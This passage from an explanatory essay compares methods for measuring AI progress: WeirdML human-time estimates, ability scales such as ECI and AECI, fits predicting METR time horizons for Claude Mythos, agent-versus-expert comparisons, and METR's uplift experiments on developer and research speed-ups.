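That error could be large, and there are no real human times to check it against. The creator guessed the times for three tasks before looking at the AI estimates. The guesses were lower than the estimates by a factor of three for a score of 25% and a factor of eight for 95%. The creator is fairly sure the models overestimate the times for the highest scores, because a person with weeks to spare can find shortcuts such as labelling the data by hand. The models' estimates also differed, sometimes by more than a factor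 of ten.

Adjusting the AI estimates to match the creator's guesses makes the time horizons three to eight times shorter. For Opus 4.6, the adjusted horizon is roughly 5 to 13 hours, a range that includes METR's estimate of 12. The creator thinks the agreement with METR is probably a coincidence. The doubling time changes much less, from 4.8 months to 5.7.

A single correction factor would not reconcile the two benchmarks for every model, though. METR's figures in this table are the TH1.1 estimates listed by Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*:

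| Model | WeirdML | METR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 24 min | 4 min | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.9 hours | 11 min | 10 |
| o1-preview | 6.2 hours | 20 min | 18 |
| GPT-5 | 14.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.6 hours | 5.9 hours | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.7 hours | 12.0 hours | 3 |

From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the time horizon grew about 20-fold on WeirdML and about 60-fold on METR's suite. METR's trend is clearly faster for these models, though WeirdML's creator describes the two trends as largely consistent.

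Some of the difference in level arises because the WeirdML estimates are for someone working without AI, whereas METR's baseliners could use it on the RE-Bench problems, which shortens the human times. The kind of work also matters. GPT-5 had a shorter time horizon when the target was a high score than when it was a low one, so tasks with the same estimated human time were not equally hard for it. WeirdML's creator suggests that a person might take as long on a task that needs a clever idea and a short program as on one that needs a lot of routine code, but AI would have a huge advantage on the second.

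This method does produce an answer in hours, but nobody knows how accurate it is. METR could check AI estimates against its timings of people on many shorter tasks. Accurate estimates there would be encouraging, but would not show that the same models can estimate the length of a 100-hour task.

### Ability scales

Item response theory can rank agents and tasks without any human times, using only a table of who passed what. A task counts as hard if only strong agents pass it, and an agent counts as strong if it passes hard tasks. That sounds circular, but a computer can find the set of abilities and difficulties that best matches the whole table at once. For a collection of benchmarks, a common formula is

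expected score = σ(a(C − D))

where C is a model's ability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise with ability. Only the difference between C and D matters. Adding 50 points to every ability and every difficulty would change nothing, so the zero point is arbitrary, and so is the size of a point. METR's method gives the scale a meaning by using the logarithm of human time in place of D.

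Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale of this kind. Nguyen and Fithian point out that without a link to human time, the index can draw on many more tests, but its scores are harder to interpret. Models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks, as long as the benchmarks overlap. Donahue's data cover 19 models, and no single benchmark has results for all of them. When a benchmark becomes too easy for the leading models, a harder one can replace it without retesting the old models.

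The index has since moved to a Bayesian model. According to Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

Ability scales have a ceiling too. If a is 0.1, a model scores 73% on a benchmark 10 points below its ability and 98% on one 40 points below, so further progress hardly changes the second score. Anthropic's internal version of the index, AECI, uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. But when Anthropic placed Claude Mythos Preview at about 190, most of the benchmarks were below 175, and the company acknowledged that few were hard enough to estimate the score precisely. Hard tasks are easier to add than long ones because nobody has to time people on them, though someone still has to write them.

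A single number also hides differences between kinds of ability. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trails it by 164 to 167 on the software benchmarks. The software score is more relevant for predicting performance on METR's tasks.

An ability score can help measure the pace of progress, although it does not show how many hours of human work a model can do. METR used AECI for this purpose when it investigated whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

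In *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, Gregory Lewis objects to this use of benchmarks. He argues that benchmark data can show which model is better but not by how much, because a small increase in score may reflect a large gain in real capability, or the reverse. If so, the data cannot show whether progress is accelerating. Item response theory answers only part of the objection. Each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success on a given test by a fixed factor, so the size of a difference in ability is meaningful for the tests. But equal steps on the scale may not be equally important outside them.

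METR's November post has an appendix on modelling a measure called MCI. Judging by the name, MCI is probably a capability index like ECI. Kinniment and colleagues treat it separately from their time-horizon diagnostics.

### Predicting a time horizon from an ability score

Many models have both an ability score and a METR time horizon, so researchers have used one to predict the other. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI fitted a straight line relating ability to the logarithm of the time horizon. On April 7, 2026, Donahue applied the same approach to newer data and predicted a time horizon of about 16 hours for Mythos, a month before METR published its result.

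Donahue's ability scores come from the benchmark results that AI companies report themselves. Mythos has a score of 186.6, compared with 177.0 for Opus 4.6, the highest of the 19 models with METR time horizons. The prediction depends on which models and what kind of curve Donahue used:

| Fit | Models | Time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | All 19 | 15.9 hours | 2.8 hours |
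| Quadratic | All 19 | 27.1 hours | 4.3 hours |
| Straight line | 14 newer models | 16.4 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Quadratic | 14 newer models | 16.1 hours | 1.4 hours |

A cubic curve gave 7.7 hours. Donahue preferred the fits to the newer models because those fits agreed with each other and had the smallest errors, typically 9–11%, when predicting a model left out of the fit. Predictions from six individual benchmarks ranged from 5.4 to 18.1 hours, with a median of 10.5.

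METR's estimate was "at least 16 hours", or 17.4 in its data file. METR's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours is too wide to confirm the forecast, even though the estimate appears to match it. The interval is also compatible with 10.5 or 27.1 hours and excludes only the lowest prediction. The 80% time horizon is a better test because it is well inside the range of TH1.1. METR measured it at 3.1 hours, with an interval of 1.6 to 6.7. Both straight lines come close to that, while the quadratic curve for the newer models falls just below the interval.

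The same line can support two different forecasts. It predicts a time horizon of 16 hours for Mythos, about 1.8 times the roughly 9 hours it predicts for Opus 4.6. But METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and multiplying that by 1.8 gives 22 hours for Mythos. Which forecast is better depends on whether Opus 4.6 was lucky on METR's tasks or is unusually good at them for its general ability. Donahue suspects that Anthropic may have optimised the model for this kind of work.

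More benchmarks would make the ability score more precise, but the forecast would still be an extrapolation. Mythos scores almost ten points higher than any model used to fit the line, and the highest data point in the fit is METR's very uncertain estimate for Opus 4.6. The benchmarks also contain no information about how long their tasks take people. If difficulty for AI levels off or rises steeply beyond 30 hours of human time, as Nguyen and Fithian warn it might, the line will be wrong there even if it fits shorter tasks well.

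By autumn, people were extrapolating much further, including in the ECI-based estimates that Naam criticises. For the same models, Naam finds that time horizons predicted from ECI at 80% success are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap reflects the difference between benchmark tasks and everyday work, and no ability scale built from benchmarks could remove that part.

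### Comparing agents with experts

An open-ended task, such as making a program run as fast as possible, has no pass mark, so better work can still earn a higher score. An agent and a group of experts can work on the same problem with the same time budget, and the evaluator compares their scores. The experts need only work for that long, even if matching the agent's result would have taken them much longer.

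Kinniment and colleagues report that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. To convert such a result into hours of human work, METR would need to know how people's scores rise with time. Suppose experts make a program ten times faster in eight hours, and an agent makes it fifteen times faster. Experts would need more than eight hours to match the agent, but to find out how much more, METR would have to pay them to continue until they reached fifteen. Once agents outscore people, this approach therefore requires the same long human attempts that are already in short supply.

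Anthropic has attached human times to scores of this kind. Donahue reproduces results from the system card for Mythos, the company's report on the model's abilities and risks. Three of the tasks have a score that Anthropic considers equivalent to 40 hours of human work:

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos | 40-hour score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel (low-level code) | 252× | 190× | 399× | 300× |
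| Time-series prediction (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 | 5.3 |
| Writing a compiler | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% |

Mythos passes the 40-hour mark on two of the three tasks, but this does not give it a 40-hour time horizon, because three narrow tasks are too few to represent long work in general. Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5 on all three, in some cases only slightly, although METR estimates that its time horizon is more than twice as long. On a fourth task, speeding up the training of a language model, Anthropic equates a fourfold gain with 4 to 8 hours of human work. Mythos achieved a 52-fold gain, far above the largest gain that has been matched to a human time.

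METR has also tested models on work that needs judgment and that code cannot score. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, which METR researchers graded. According to Newsroom America, METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. Still, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 received a grade of "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Presumably a design can clear METR's bar without being one its researchers would use. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

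Models still have plenty of room to improve on these tasks, so there is no ceiling problem yet. But someone qualified has to read every answer, and a grade such as "borderline above the bar" does not translate into hours. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

Hong, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work and none met the standard it expects of employees. Two of the six had the highest ECI scores, so a top score on that scale does not guarantee acceptable work in an ordinary job.

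### How much AI speeds people up

Evaluators can also measure how much faster people work with AI. METR found this hard to measure by comparing work done with and without AI. In an experiment using data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 20% longer when they used AI tools. METR began a larger experiment that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) consider its data unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long they had spent on each task.

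METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot that avoids some of these problems. Every participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, so nobody had to work without AI.

People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. The method needs one working day from each participant, however long the task would take someone without AI, so the time required from each participant does not grow as models improve.

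The result comes from a single optimisation task, so adding participants would not show whether the speed-up is similar on other work. The comparison would also get harder with much stronger models. If people using a future model matched the eight-hour result in 20 minutes, they might spend much of that time reading the instructions, and METR would need a harder task.

A speed-up of 1.8 times cannot be converted into a time horizon, because a model might save people the same amount of time by finishing long pieces of work alone or by doing many short ones quickly while people make the decisions. The pilot also measured how much more Fable 5 helps than Opus 4.6, not how much either helps compared with no AI.

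In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) tries to infer that larger figure from an ability scale, AECI. Cotra starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress on AECI has roughly doubled. Progress comes partly from using more computing power and partly from better methods, so if computing power grows no faster than before, methods must be improving about two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so labour must increase by the square of the speed-up in methods, or about four to nine times. After allowing for new ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates about ten times, and calls the figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

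Squaring magnifies any error in the starting figure. When METR included other companies' models, it got a figure of 1.4 times for the speed-up in progress. With that figure, similar assumptions give a labour speed-up of only about three times before the final allowance.

Kwa had predicted a similar situation in April. He thought METR might be able to tell whether the next year's AI makes people ten times as productive, and whether AI is on course to improve its own software at a runaway pace, without knowing whether the AI's time horizon is longer than 200 hours. METR has not yet measured a tenfold speed-up directly. Doing so would require a comparison with people working without AI, which developers in METR's earlier experiment increasingly refused to do.
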